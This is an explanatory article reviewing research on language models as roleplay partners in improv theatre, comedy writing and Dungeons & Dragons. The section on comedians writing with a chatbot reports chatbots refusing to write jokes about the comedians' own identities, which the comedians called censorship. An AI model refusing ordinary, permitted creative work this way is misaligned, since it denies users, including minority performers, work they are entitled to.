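# Can language models replace human partners in roleplay? How researchers test it

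## What it means to replace a human in roleplay

Roleplay means speaking and acting as a character in a shared story that nobody has planned in advance. Improvising actors do it on stage when they make up a scene from an audience's suggestion. Players of tabletop role-playing games, such as Dungeons & Dragons (1974), do it with dice to settle uncertain outcomes. Another form is interactive fiction, in which the story depends on what a reader or player says or does. Many people now also talk with a language model, a program trained to continue text, that answers in an assigned character. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, put the monthly users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai in the tens of millions.

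Whether a model can replace a human partner depends on what the human does. In a tabletop game, for example, one participant, the game master, describes the world, plays its minor characters and rules on what the players attempt. Dungeons & Dragons players call this person the Dungeon Master. The official rules, in D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, list seven jobs for the role, including actor, referee, improviser and teacher.

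### A scene at a game table

In an invented example, Ruth is the game master of a roleplaying game in its ninth session. Owen plays Brannoch, a ferryman, and Mina plays Tace, a smuggler. Ruth describes a river at night and an empty boat drifting with its rope cut. "That's my brother's boat," Owen says, as Brannoch. Nobody has heard of a brother before. Ruth thinks for a second, then says, "Then you know the knot on the bow. Your mother tied it that way. He stopped after the funeral."

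Owen asks about the brother and Ruth answers, and they go on for so long that Mina picks up her phone. Ruth turns to her and says that Mina's character, Tace, finds a lantern under the bench. It is still warm and has a dent in the lid, and it's the one Tace sold to a stranger in session three. Mina puts the phone down. "I tell him," she says. "I sold it to his brother, and I knew where he was going." Owen, delighted, says "oh, that's awful" in his own voice, and then Brannoch throws the lantern into the river.

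Owen's brother is what improvisers call an offer, a new fact about the fiction that the others can take up or drop. Ruth took it up and added a knot, a mother and a funeral. She was following the improviser's rule of "yes, and", which is to accept what a partner has established and add to it. Cho and May (2020), in *Grounding Conversations with Improvised Dialogues*, collected more than 26,000 examples from an improv podcast and from film scripts, and sorted 200 of them by type. Only 15% contained open agreement such as "yeah" or "sure"; in 78% the speaker accepted the fiction implicitly, as Ruth did. In the other 7%, the speaker refused something without denying the fiction. For example, a character who hears that everyone must say the chant to the king declines because the chant is too erotic, but still accepts that the king and the chant exist. Contradicting the fiction breaks the rule.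 If Ruth had answered that the boat belonged to the town guard, she would have removed Owen's brother from the story.

Ruth had to remember the lantern from session three, and she gave it to Mina because Mina had drifted off. D&D Beyond's rules ask for both remembering details and drawing players in. They say to open each session with a recap, check in on every character, and keep one player from doing all the talking. They also tell the group to agree beforehand on subjects that somebody at the table doesn't want in the game. A good game master also bends procedure for fun. In the example of play on Roll20, a site for playing such games online, the game master lets a fighter jump in front of a friend out of turn to give him a heroic moment.

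Roleplay also takes nerve. Mina offered her confession even though it could have wrecked her character's friendship with Brannoch. In *The Theater Stage as Laboratory*, Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025), who work with a troupe that improvises alongside AI, list what improvisation demands: close listening to words and gestures, split-second reactions, quick empathy with partners and audience, and memory for the story. They add that improvisation "celebrates failure", so performers can take risks.

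Philosophers describe the same skill as mutual modelling. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, imagine Roberta playing a Ruthless Queen and Callum playing Cadenza the Bard. Each keeps a mental picture of both characters and revises it when the other player does something surprising. But if the bard starts lecturing on the Navier-Stokes equations, Roberta may instead drop the Queen's voice and talk to Callum about what belongs in the game. Owen also steps out of character when he says "oh, that's awful," but he is enjoying it and steps straight back in.

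### How a language model comes to play a character

Developers first train a large neural network on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) to every token that could follow. To produce writing, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

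To predict novels, interviews and forum quarrels well, a model has to keep track of who is talking and what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a model at this stage the opening of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference.

In post-training, the next stage, developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model has already learned. Research on *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a trait, provides some support for this view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions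 form early in the first stage and that the early versions still steer the post-trained model.

For roleplay, somebody then writes a persona, a description of the character's traits, history, relationships, goals and manner of speech. The model receives the persona before the conversation and continues the text as that character would. A commercial chatbot has already been trained to play one character, so anyone who asks it to be Brannoch is asking it to play a different one.

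The best-known account of this is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), published in *Nature* that November. It proposes describing everything a chatbot says as role play, so that people can use words such as "wants" and "believes" for the character without applying them to the machine. It compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because the model has not studied a part in advance. The model starts from a range of characters that would fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range.

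Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one. A model doesn't. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a model running a murder mystery this way has not settled who the murderer is until a player asks. Shanahan and colleagues note that an easy fix is for the model to write the object down in notes the user does not see. Many current models already write hidden reasoning before they reply, so any roleplay system that keeps those notes from one turn to the next can use this fix.

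Their account dealt with models before post-training, and they said it was unclear how well it would survive that stage. Marks and colleagues apply a version of it to finished assistants but are unsure how complete it is. Keeling and Street dispute that there is a player behind a chatbot's character, since different copies of a model, or different models, may produce successive lines. In the game with the Queen, they argue, Callum doesn't need to credit the Queen with a mind of her own, because he can predict her at least as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants the game to go well. A chatbot's character has no such player behind it, so if there is a mind anywhere, on their view, it belongs to the character, which exists in the conversation itself. They claim only that this is plausible, and only for someone who accepts that having a mind amounts to being best predicted as having one.

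We can leave the metaphysics open here, but the missing player matters in practice. Mina was bored, while her character, Tace, was fine. A human partner attends to both the person and the character, and a model must do the same to replace one.

### Whether the model believes its lines

A human player can say "the aether carries light" as a Victorian naturalist without believing it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether this is also true of models. They had two models play 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic types from past eras. For each persona, they wrote statements now known to be false that the persona would have accepted, and matched them with false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

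The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on that activity to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. A written persona was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, answer every question about its name, birthplace and occupation in character, but the probe showed little change inside the model. Even after the researchers trained the model further on 300 question-and-answer examples per persona, the probe's scores for the period beliefs rose by only 0.05.

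Then they inserted a period belief into the conversation as the model's own statement and challenged it by asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After that training, the model stood by the claim 14% of the time. A more extensive procedure, which trains the model on a short constitution for the character and then on self-descriptions written as the character, raised that rate to 62% and moved the probe score by 0.124.

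The probe may be picking up how plausible a sentence sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, and both models are far behind the best of late 2026. The internal shift was also clearer in the larger of the two, so the result may not carry over to bigger systems. Within these limits, it suggests that a model can perform an ordinary persona while keeping it separate from what it knows, much as Owen does. The trained model often stayed in character while it retracted the claim, which is a drawback in a scene partner because a convincing Victorian would not give up the aether at the first polite doubt.

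### Four questions inside one

Put a model in Ruth's chair and ask whether it can substitute for her. The question runs together four others:

- Can people tell it from a human?
- Do people rate what it writes as good?
- Does it do the partner's job over time?
- Would people choose it, knowing what it is?

Suppose the model writes the line about the mother's knot. A stranger comparing it with one of Ruth's lines may be unable to tell which one a person wrote, and may prefer the model's. But judging a single line can't show whether the model will give the lantern to the wrong character six sessions after the sale, or keep exchanging well-written lines with Owen while Mina reads her phone.

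Conversely, Owen may realise within a minute that he is playing with a machine, because three polished paragraphs arrive in four seconds, and still get a good campaign out of it. Telling machine from human is also a less reliable measure than it looks, because the humans can imitate a machine. Mirowski and colleagues describe shows in which some actors repeat a chatbot's lines that they hear through an earpiece, and the other actors learned to "sound like an AI" while the audience tried to spot who was using the chatbot.

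People may also choose a partner for reasons other than how well it plays. Owen and Mina might agree that the model ran the better session and still want Ruth next week, because she is their friend and she was laughing too. Someone who has no group, or who dreads looking silly in front of one, might pick the model while thinking it mediocre. Experiments on emotional support, which involve no fiction, show that people's choices and ratings can differ. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people pick between replies labelled as human and replies labelled as AI. Participants mostly picked the human replies but rated the AI's higher. In the three experiments by Shi and colleagues, which offered a conversation, between 63% and 76% of participants chose the AI, but only those who had chosen it rated it above a human.

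The human option in that study was a stranger. When Shi and colleagues asked in a separate study about talking to "a human" on personal matters, without specifying a stranger, more people preferred the human, perhaps because they had a friend or a therapist in mind. Preferring a model to a stranger therefore doesn't show that people would prefer it to someone they know, like Ruth.

### What a test has to settle

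Comparing a model with people requires a human baseline, meaning people who do the same task under the same conditions. The choice of people makes a large difference. Wenger and colleagues used replies from five undergraduate research assistants in their first study and from trained crisis responders in a later one. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) also used both amateurs and crisis responders. In a game, the amateur would be somebody running a first session from the rulebook. A model could easily outdo that person and still be much worse than a game master with twenty years' practice.

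The length of the interaction matters as much. Wenger's participants read single replies, Shi's talked for five minutes, and another group in Shi's work talked with ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Most of what Ruth did well shows up only after several weeks of play.

A third decision, easy to miss in a write-up, is whether a person selects the model's lines. In *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026), a study of a podcast in which ChatGPT helps run a Dungeons & Dragons game, the human game master picked among the model's ideas, edited them and adjusted the rules around them. A person who does this is doing part of the partner's job, so the score measures the person and the model together.

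The judge can be a spectator or the partner. Ovsyannikova and colleagues used spectators, who read replies meant for somebody else. A spectator reading the transcript of the ferry scene would see good dialogue but no sign that Mina had stopped listening. Researchers also decide whether raters know if a human or an AI wrote each reply. Several experiments found that an AI label lowers ratings, though in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) people preferred the AI's relationship advice regardless of the label.

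Finally, the rater may be a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output and is cheap enough to use on thousands of scenes. Sturgeon and colleagues used one to rate how far their Darwin stayed in character. Shi and colleagues had one rate the empathy in the text of their AI's replies, and its ratings were the same whether or not the participant had asked for an AI. The participants, who were rating a conversation they had been part of, reported more empathy when they had asked for one.

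## Improvised theatre and comedy with lines written by AI

Improvisers were performing with language models years before ChatGPT. In 2016 Piotr Mirowski and Kory Mathewson, both improvisers and AI researchers, began to appear on stage with a chatbot in the body of a small robot. They had trained it on film subtitles, and most of the comedy came from the human actor's attempts to justify whatever the robot said. In 2018, as Mirowski and colleagues recount, the two formed a larger troupe, Improbotics, in which human actors speak the chatbot's lines. They argue that a theatre is a better place to judge machine humour than an online survey, because the audience has paid, expects a good time and reacts on the spot. The drawback is that the model's lines reach the audience through at least one person, and usually two or three.

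### Cyborgs and Puppets

Mathewson and Mirowski (2018), in *Improbotics*, describe a show with three kinds of performer. A Cyborg speaks lines from a chatbot, heard through headphones. A Puppet speaks lines that a hidden colleague, the Puppet Master, types during the scene. Free-will Humans make up their own lines. Everyone on stage wears headphones, and the same synthetic voice reads the lines to Cyborgs and Puppets, so neither the audience nor the other actors can tell the roles apart by the equipment. Scenes start from an audience suggestion, such as advice a grandparent might give, and run for three to six minutes. At the end, the audience votes on which role each performer played.

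The Puppet is a good control. An actor with a voice in one ear is slow and distracted, whoever wrote the words, so comparing a Cyborg with an ordinary improviser would confuse the effect of the headphones with the effect of the chatbot. A Cyborg and a Puppet differ in little except who writes their lines. But Mathewson and Mirowski made little use of this control. They pooled the performers' ratings across roles, arguing that one hampered performer makes the whole scene worse. On the audience's votes, they report only anecdotally that some spectators at two of the six London shows mistook a Free-will Human for a Cyborg.

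Mathewson and Mirowski compared 334 lines from the Puppet Master, 2,248 from the chatbot, 410 from Free-will Humans and 1,675 from two published plays, one of them *A Streetcar Named Desire*. For each group they measured word and sentence length, the share of difficult words, spelling and grammar mistakes, and sentiment, which a program scores from how positive or negative the wording is. The Puppet Master wrote shorter lines than the chatbot or the playwrights, made considerably more mistakes and sounded slightly more cheerful. Lines people spoke freely were longer than lines people typed. The researchers attributed the mistakes to time pressure and the cheerfulness to training in "yes, and".

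Both explanations are plausible, but these measurements are weak evidence of who was the better scene partner. Ruth's line about the knot on the bow, for example, would score only as short, simple and a bit gloomy.

The show was a weak test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. Its inventors call it "relatively easy to solve by an attentive audience", which could look for typos read aloud ("dessert" for "desert"), ignored information and late replies. The vote was meant to involve the audience and give the actors a constraint to play against. Some actors also bluffed by behaving robotically. Text-only imitation tests avoid most of these problems, since nobody sees an actor wait for a line.

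The performers' comments are more useful. One compared the Cyborg to a very new improviser with strange impulses. Others found that they had to drive the scene themselves, which could be lonely, and that the Cyborg rarely brought back a character or an object that had mattered earlier. Mathewson and Mirowski explain that their chatbot could stay on theme, producing lines about seafaring and sword fights when given the words "ship" and "pirate", but did not keep track of relationships or of what each character wanted.

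The Improbotics system was also slow, with a median response time of more than two seconds and some responses taking four. People in conversation often leave gaps of only 200 milliseconds between turns, by predicting how the other person's sentence will end. Good improvisers covered the wait with gesture and emotion.

### Twenty-six shows in Edinburgh

For the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe, the troupe replaced its old chatbot with three large language models running at once: OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Designing and Evaluating Dialogue LLMs for Co-Creative Improvised Theatre* (Branch, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on the run of 26 shows, with 20 improvisers and more than 1,750 spectators.

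To generate the Cyborg's lines, a microphone at the front of the stage picked up the dialogue and speech-recognition software turned it into text. The software couldn't identify speakers or detect what they were doing, so an operator typed in names and notes about the scene. A program added standing instructions for the game in progress, such as staying in character and giving comically bad advice in "Couples' Therapy". All three models then produced a continuous stream of possible lines. A curator read the stream on a tablet and sent the best line to the Cyborg's earpiece without knowing which model had written it. The curators picked lines from all three models about equally often, after adjusting for how many lines each model produced.

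In one scene an actor playing Paul brought the Cyborg home to meet his parents, who were serving ketchup soup, which the audience had suggested. The Cyborg praised the soup as warming and comforting, and later remarked, "I can already tell where Paul gets his hospitality from." Both lines accept the premise but add little to it, whereas Ruth added a mother and a funeral to Owen's boat. The models also had trouble sustaining a character across encounters. In "Speed Dating" the troupe's robot met one eccentric suitor after another, and a human in that role would gradually have revealed what the character liked. The AI could not keep its criteria consistent, so the game depended on its reactions to each suitor's outlandish offers.

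After the shows, 150 spectators answered at least part of a survey. On scales up to 100, they gave the AI an average of 33 for communicating naturally, 45 for having a mind of its own, 53 for responding much as a human would and 64 for looking like a machine. The highest score, 76, was for being "ignorant of the scenes". Yet more than half also thought its lines responded to what was happening on stage. Both results could hold if the lines matched the last thing somebody had said but missed the situation around it, roughly as in the ketchup soup scene. Branch and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble was that the system couldn't tell speakers apart.

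Branch and colleagues offer these figures for discussion and decline to make statistical claims from them. Fewer than one in ten spectators responded, and far more respondents came out of curiosity about robots or AI than out of a love of improv. Nobody rated a human improviser on the same scales, so we don't know how a nervous beginner would have scored for naturalness. The figure of 33 also reflects the whole system, including the misheard words and the delay.

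The improvisers filled in 21 surveys, with mixed opinions. Some enjoyed the puns, and one said the AI could rap better than they could under pressure. Another compared a long scene with it to performing with a five-year-old. One named the lack of "yes, and" as the biggest challenge, and several mentioned waiting for lines. Expectations probably affected the audience's answers too. In the fuller tallies that Mirowski and colleagues later presented, 50 spectators said the AI had performed as well as they expected, 29 said worse and 25 said better.

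### Whether a sensible partner is less funny

The move to better models started an argument inside the company. The old chatbots produced non sequiturs, and audiences laughed as the actors struggled to make sense of them. The 2023 models gave reasonable, appropriate replies, and the scenes seemed to lose some of their fun. Some members concluded that the humour came from absurdity, so every improvement in the model would make the show less funny. Others expected the show to become interesting in a different way once audiences stopped laughing at the AI.

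The troupe responded by writing games in which the AI could play an ordinary character, such as a date, a therapy client or a wedding guest giving a speech. Because chatbots by default produce helpful, rather bland text, the troupe also gave the operator buttons that asked for "more snarky" or "more punny" lines. Instructions to be sarcastic and pithy helped in moderation.

The audience survey gives the first camp some support. Mirowski and colleagues report that, when asked what they liked most, 98 people chose watching the improvisers make sense of the AI's strange and funny ideas. Another 39 chose the stories that the humans and the robot made together, and only 14 chose the robot's own ideas. But all three models were of similar ability, so the run could not show how audience laughter changes as a model improves. Testing that would require a weaker and a stronger model to play the same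 games on alternate nights. At least one reviewer thought the AI was funnier than the cast.

For our question, the argument matters mostly because it shows that an audience's laughter is a poor measure of how good a partner the AI is. One improviser described a night when the AI produced more non sequiturs than usual. The audience very much enjoyed watching the cast adapt, but the cast had to do more to steer the plot. A partner that constantly needs rescuing can make for a good evening, but Owen and Mina would tire of it by the third session.

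### Human and machine jokes on the same topics

Improbotics did not directly compare human and AI material, but two later experiments did. In each, the same performers delivered both human and AI jokes.

*Evaluating Humor Generation in an Improvisational Comedy Setting* (Winters and Van der Stockt, 2024) compared comedians' own jokes with jokes by GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, on Flemish television, in Dutch. The audience supplied nine suggestions over three improv games. For each suggestion, each of three comedians performed one joke of their own and one by GPT-4, for 54 jokes in all. Forty people rated every joke on a four-point scale, giving 2,160 ratings.

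Pairing each comedian's own joke with the AI joke for the same suggestion gives 27 pairs and 1,080 comparisons by individual raters. Raters scored the human joke higher in 34.6% of comparisons, the AI joke higher in 29.7%, and the two equally in 35.7%. When raters had a preference, they preferred the human joke about 54% of the time. The average ratings were also close, at 2.67 for the human jokes and 2.59 for the AI jokes. However, the AI jokes received more votes for best joke. Winters and Van der Stockt suggest that the comedians were more consistent and that GPT-4 occasionally wrote a standout joke.

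This design is fair in one important respect, because a comedian's good delivery helped both jokes in a pair. But the comedians knew which joke was their own and may have performed it with more or less conviction. The 1,080 comparisons come from only 27 pairs, three comedians and one audience, so they provide much less information than 1,080 separate trials would. The researchers also chose the AI jokes from GPT-4's outputs, while the comedians improvised theirs live.

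The second experiment measured laughter. Joe Toplyn, a comedy writer, built Witscript, a program that writes jokes by combining his own joke formulas with a GPT model. In *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (2025), he and Ori Amir compared it with a veteran writer for an American late-night show. Both sides had three days to write jokes on eight news topics. A stand-up comedian then performed the jokes in two sets at the same club, to audiences of 35 and 15 people. In the first set, four topics had the human writer's punchlines and four had Witscript's, and the second set swapped them. The comedian did not know which were which, which removes one of the worries about the television test.

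To turn a laugh into a number, Toplyn and Amir converted the recording into decibels with the formula

dB = 20 × log₁₀(|s| + 0.000001)

where s is the height of the sound wave at a given instant and the tiny constant keeps the logarithm defined during silence. They then added up the area under the decibel curve for as long as the laugh lasted. The result, in decibel-seconds, equals the average level multiplied by the duration.

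The biggest laugh of either set went to a Witscript joke about astronauts turning rocks into food, which called this great news for anyone with a craving for pebble pie. The audience laughed for 4.79 seconds, and the laugh scored 241 decibel-seconds, an average of about 50 decibels. The human writer's joke on the same topic, in the other set, scored 236 over 4.62 seconds. Decibels are logarithmic, so a sound wave with ten times the amplitude adds only 20 decibels, and a laugh's length affects the score more than its loudness. On a topic about British children's diets, the human joke got a short burst of laughter with a median of 57 decibels, while the Witscript joke got a laugh twice as long with a median of 40. Witscript scored higher, with 70 decibel-seconds to 46, but it is debatable whether its joke was funnier, and the two laughs came from different audiences.

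In the larger audience, the Witscript jokes averaged 106 decibel-seconds and the human jokes 104. In the smaller one, the human jokes were well ahead, 99 to 66. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with only four jokes on each side. The study used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each Witscript joke with each human joke, 16 pairs in all, and counts how many each side wins. Each side won half. With so few jokes, a result can pass the usual 5% threshold only if one side wins all 16 pairs, so even 15 wins would not have been significant.

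Showing that two writers are equal takes far more jokes. In most of the groups, the laughs had a standard deviation of around 90 decibel-seconds, about as large as the average laugh. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 decibel-seconds would require roughly 300 jokes from each writer.

Toplyn and Amir concede that the sample is too small for this, but note that the chess computer Deep Blue made history in 1997 after only six games against Garry Kasparov. They argue that if writing monologue jokes required full human intelligence, no machine joke should beat any of a professional's, and several did. This standard is too easy to meet, because a joke's reception varies so much from night to night that a keen amateur with four jokes would probably beat a professional's weakest one too.

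Toplyn also had a stake in the result, since he built Witscript. He chose the eight topics from Amir's list of headlines for their comic potential, reworded them, and picked which of Witscript's jokes to submit. Toplyn and Amir answer that the human writer picked his own best jokes too. That makes the contest fairer, but it means both sides had a professional comedy writer as editor, and editing is a large part of comedy writing. Together with the television test, the experiment suggests that by 2024 a model could supply single jokes in the same range as a professional's if a skilled person chose from its output. Both tests used models that are now far behind the best, so current models can probably do at least as well.

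### Comedians writing with a chatbot

Professional comedians who worked with such models were less impressed. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, ran three-hour workshops with 20 of them, ten at the 2023 Edinburgh Fringe and ten online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then answered questionnaires and joined a group discussion.

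One questionnaire produced a Creativity Support Index, a score from 0 to 100 based on ratings of exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration and whether the results were worth the effort. The chatbots averaged 54.6, on a scale where 90 counts as excellent and 50 as mediocre. Most of the comedians enjoyed the session, but most took no pride in what they had written and did not find it unique. One participant's description, "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist", has become the study's best-known result.

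Participants also complained about refusals. Comedians often joke about their own identity, but the chatbots sometimes treated it as a sensitive subject and declined to write about it. Participants called this censorship because it removed minority performers' perspectives and kept mainstream ones. In an improvised scene, such refusals would break the "yes, and" rule, because a partner who found the premise inappropriate would have to stop the fiction to say so.

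Every participant already used AI in their work, so the sample was friendlier to it than comedians in general, and Mirowski and colleagues note that this probably raised the scores. Full-time stand-ups scored the chatbots lower than improvisers and other theatre performers did. But the study used ordinary chat interfaces with no special set-up, and a more elaborate system might have done better. The index measures how well a tool helps somebody write, and a poor writing tool might still be a tolerable scene partner, because an improviser can make something out of a cliché once it has been said aloud.

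### What the people on stage supplied

In each of these performances, a person chose which of the model's lines the audience would hear. This choice can have a large effect. Suppose one in five of a model's lines would work in a given scene, and a curator sees four independent lines and always spots a good one if there is one. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so selection alone almost triples the success rate. With ten lines, the chance would be 89%.

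Real curators fall short of this. At Edinburgh they had to follow the scene while reading a stream of lines that arrived late, and Branch and colleagues say the curators did not consistently pick the most appropriate one. One cast member, used to feeding lines privately to an earpiece, kept pressing the button too early in the robot's scenes, so the robot talked over the other actors. The selection could therefore have made the models look better or worse than they were, and no experiment here measured which. Researchers could easily check this by sending the Cyborg a random line from the stream on some nights and a chosen one on others.

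The troupe has since given the Cyborg more say over the lines. Mirowski and colleagues describe how it replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses in 2024, and the Cyborg now reads several candidate lines while trying to keep eye contact with the other actors. Brighton Fringe's *Improbotics Presents* describes this year's show as still using glasses that feed actors lines from a chatbot. In Reuters' *The promise and perils of AI in theatre* (2026), Mirowski says that the cast has 11 people and that the company is also hiring somebody to run the AI full time. He describes this as a deliberate choice to give more people a part in the show, so it isn't evidence that current models need an operator.

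The actors also supplied the voice, the face and the timing. One Edinburgh improviser thought the AI's lines in a long scene were good and the Cyborg's performance made them excellent. Technology is catching up on part of this. *DRAMA-Eval* (October 2026) tests systems that generate the speech of whole scenes with several characters. A model judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each generated scene with a real recording, and a score of 50 means the two did equally well. The best system, SeedAudio, scored 64.2 for local expressiveness in Chinese and 57.0 in English, so the judge preferred it to the real recordings on this measure. The exact margin is somewhat uncertain, because the judge agreed with individual human listeners only about 65% of the time on a related measure, how well the speech followed instructions. These systems also speak lines from a script, which is a different skill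 from deciding in the moment to hold a pause.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Human, Funnier*, built an online AI comedian that performed without a human. They first interviewed five comedians and studied 50 stand-up videos. The comedians stressed having a distinct identity to joke about, and one of them, a male kindergarten teacher, based his act on that identity. They also said that experienced performers pause after a punchline whether or not the audience laughs. The AI comedian had a synthetic voice and a plain robot avatar, and the researchers instructed it to joke about being an AI and to pause after each punchline. Its words appeared on screen one line at a time while the audience pressed buttons for laughter and applause.

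In tests with 32 people, audiences found this comedian funnier than a baseline GPT agent that did not use its machine identity in this way. The comparison included no human comedian, so the study doesn't show how close the AI came to one. It does suggest that some of the blandness in the workshops came from how people prompted the AI, and that a model does better with a definite point of view.

A stand-up set is also much easier to hand over to AI than a scene. One performer speaks every line, and a joke that fails no longer matters once the next one starts. Both matched tests used jokes that were complete within a few seconds. In a scene, a line has to give the next person something to respond to. An Edinburgh actor who had played the Cyborg in a long scene thought the AI's lines were very relevant to what the others were saying. But the story still lacked one piece of information that would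 have given it an ending. The actor knew what was missing but had no way to say it, and felt "frustrated and helpless" as the other improvisers went on without it.

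## Models as game masters and players in tabletop role-playing games

Mistakes are sometimes easier to identify in a tabletop game than in an improvised scene because the game has written rules. When a player's warrior swings at a goblin in Dungeons & Dragons, the player rolls a twenty-sided die and adds a bonus for skill. The attack hits if the total is at least the goblin's armour class. With a bonus of 6 against an armour class of 15, the player needs a roll of 9 or more. If the game master announces that a roll of 4 hit, everyone at the table can see the mistake.

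But the rules settle only a small part of what happens. A chess player picks from a list of legal moves, while Owen can have his ferryman throw a lantern into a river. Ruth knows who cut the rope on the boat, and her players don't. The people at the table also want different things from the evening, and the rules don't measure how well they played. *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Simon Ellis and James Hendler proposed the game in 2017 as AI's next challenge after chess and Go, which have two players, no hidden information and a clear winner.

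### Writing the next turn

Callison-Burch and colleagues turned that proposal into an experiment, presented in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. With the company's permission, they copied 896 campaigns from the forums of D&D Beyond, where people play by post. Each player writes a message describing what their character does, and the others reply when they have time. The collection contained about 815,000 turns, 58 million words and 532,000 dice rolls.

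They then labelled each turn with the state of the game, such as a character's name, class (wizard or fighter, for example), pronouns and possessions, and whether a fight was under way. Simple rules covered about 60% of turns, and a classifier filled in the rest. One rule assigned each character the class its player mentioned most often, and another treated a fight as over once nobody had made an attack roll for several turns.

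Another classifier separated in-character writing from talk about the game. The researchers trained it on a different forum, Giant in the Playground, which keeps the two on separate boards. For example, a player writes on one board that Kuros draws back his bowstring and aims at a bandit, then notes on the other that this is a surprise round and gives the dice roll.

The researchers trained LaMDA, a Google chat model, to read seven turns and write the eighth. Six raters, five of whom had played the game, judged whether each turn made sense, whether it was specific, and how interesting it was on a ten-point scale. They judged the human player's actual turn in the same way.

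| Who wrote the next turn | Made sense | Specific | Interest (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA without Dungeons & Dragons training | 81% | 85% | 3.57 |
| LaMDA trained on the transcripts | 90% | 90% | 3.91 |
| LaMDA trained on the transcripts and given the current game state | 88% | 90% | 3.96 |
| The human player | 92% | 92% | 4.17 |

The best model scored 0.21 points lower than the human on interest. Among human turns, those in character scored 1.02 points higher than those about rules and strategy, a gap about five times as large. The raters agreed only loosely about what was interesting.

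Judging single turns favours the model here too. The average campaign ran to 910 turns, and a rater who has read only seven can't spot a contradiction with something from a month earlier. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that their raters only read the output, and that any claim about how the model plays alongside people would need a study with human players.

They also trained a model to update the labels for the game's state after each turn, and it got every label right on only 58% of turns. It was right about whether a fight was under way 82% of the time, but always giving the more common answer would have been right 89% of the time. They concluded that tracking the state of a game might need something besides a language model.

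### Models in every seat

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the DC*, gave that job to ordinary software. Their simulator, D&D Agents, stores the map and each character's remaining spells and hit points, which measure how much injury a character can take. Models play the Dungeon Master, the four heroes and the monsters. According to ScienceBlog's *What Happens When ChatGPT Rolls the Dungeons & Dragons Dice*, for a goblin to shoot an arrow, the model has to call functions that check whether the goblin still has an action and a clear shot, roll the attack, and subtract hit points if the arrow hits. It can't simply write that the arrow hits.

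The researchers ran three models from 2024 through 27 fights: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The fights varied the location, the party and its power level, and according to Live Science's *How well can AI and humans work together*, each lasted ten turns. Zeng and colleagues scored the models on six measures:

- Function Usage: did the model call the right functions?
- Parameter Fidelity: did it give them the right details?
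- State Tracking: did it keep track of what had happened in the fight?
- Tactical Optimality: did it make sensible choices, such as attacking an enemy within range?
- Function Efficiency: did it avoid needless queries?
- Acting Quality: did the characters stay in role?

Acting Quality is the measure closest to roleplay. It covers only the speech and narration the model writes, not its function calls. According to Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, an automated judge scores its two parts, persona density and trait diversity. Persona density is roughly how much of the text sounds like the character, and trait diversity is how many distinct voices the model keeps up over a fight. A model that has every character shout "Get them!" on every turn would score high on density but low on diversity.

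DeepSeek-V3 produced plenty of short first-person lines and taunts but reused the same few voices. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its wording to suit the class, so that a paladin sounded valiant and a bard witty, though not every sentence was in character. GPT-4o mixed vivid stage directions with talk about tactics, so it ranked in the middle for density of in-character lines and about level with DeepSeek-V3 for variety. The automated scores had correlations of about 0.96 to 0.98 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

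Like the word counts at Improbotics, neither part of the measure captures whether a line responds to what someone else has just said. The tactical measure can even work against good roleplay. The researchers noticed paladins making heroic speeches as they stepped into the line of fire, which is bad tactics but might be a player's favorite part of the game.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did best overall, with GPT-4o close behind and DeepSeek-V3 far behind. Claude did best partly because it used its spells freely. As Live Science points out, a single fight gives a player little reason to save anything, so the same approach could be a mistake in a full adventure.

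All three models got worse as the fights went on. They attacked enemies who were already dead and lost track of positions and injuries, although they could look up the correct figures in the software at any time. Sometimes a model checked whether an attack was allowed, was told it wasn't, and attacked anyway. ScienceBlog reports such errors in 1% of Claude's actions and 4.3% of DeepSeek-V3's. If errors were independent, Claude would have a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting through 50 actions without one, and DeepSeek-V3 would have an 11% chance (0.957⁵⁰). The fights lasted ten turns, while Ruth had to remember her lantern for six sessions.

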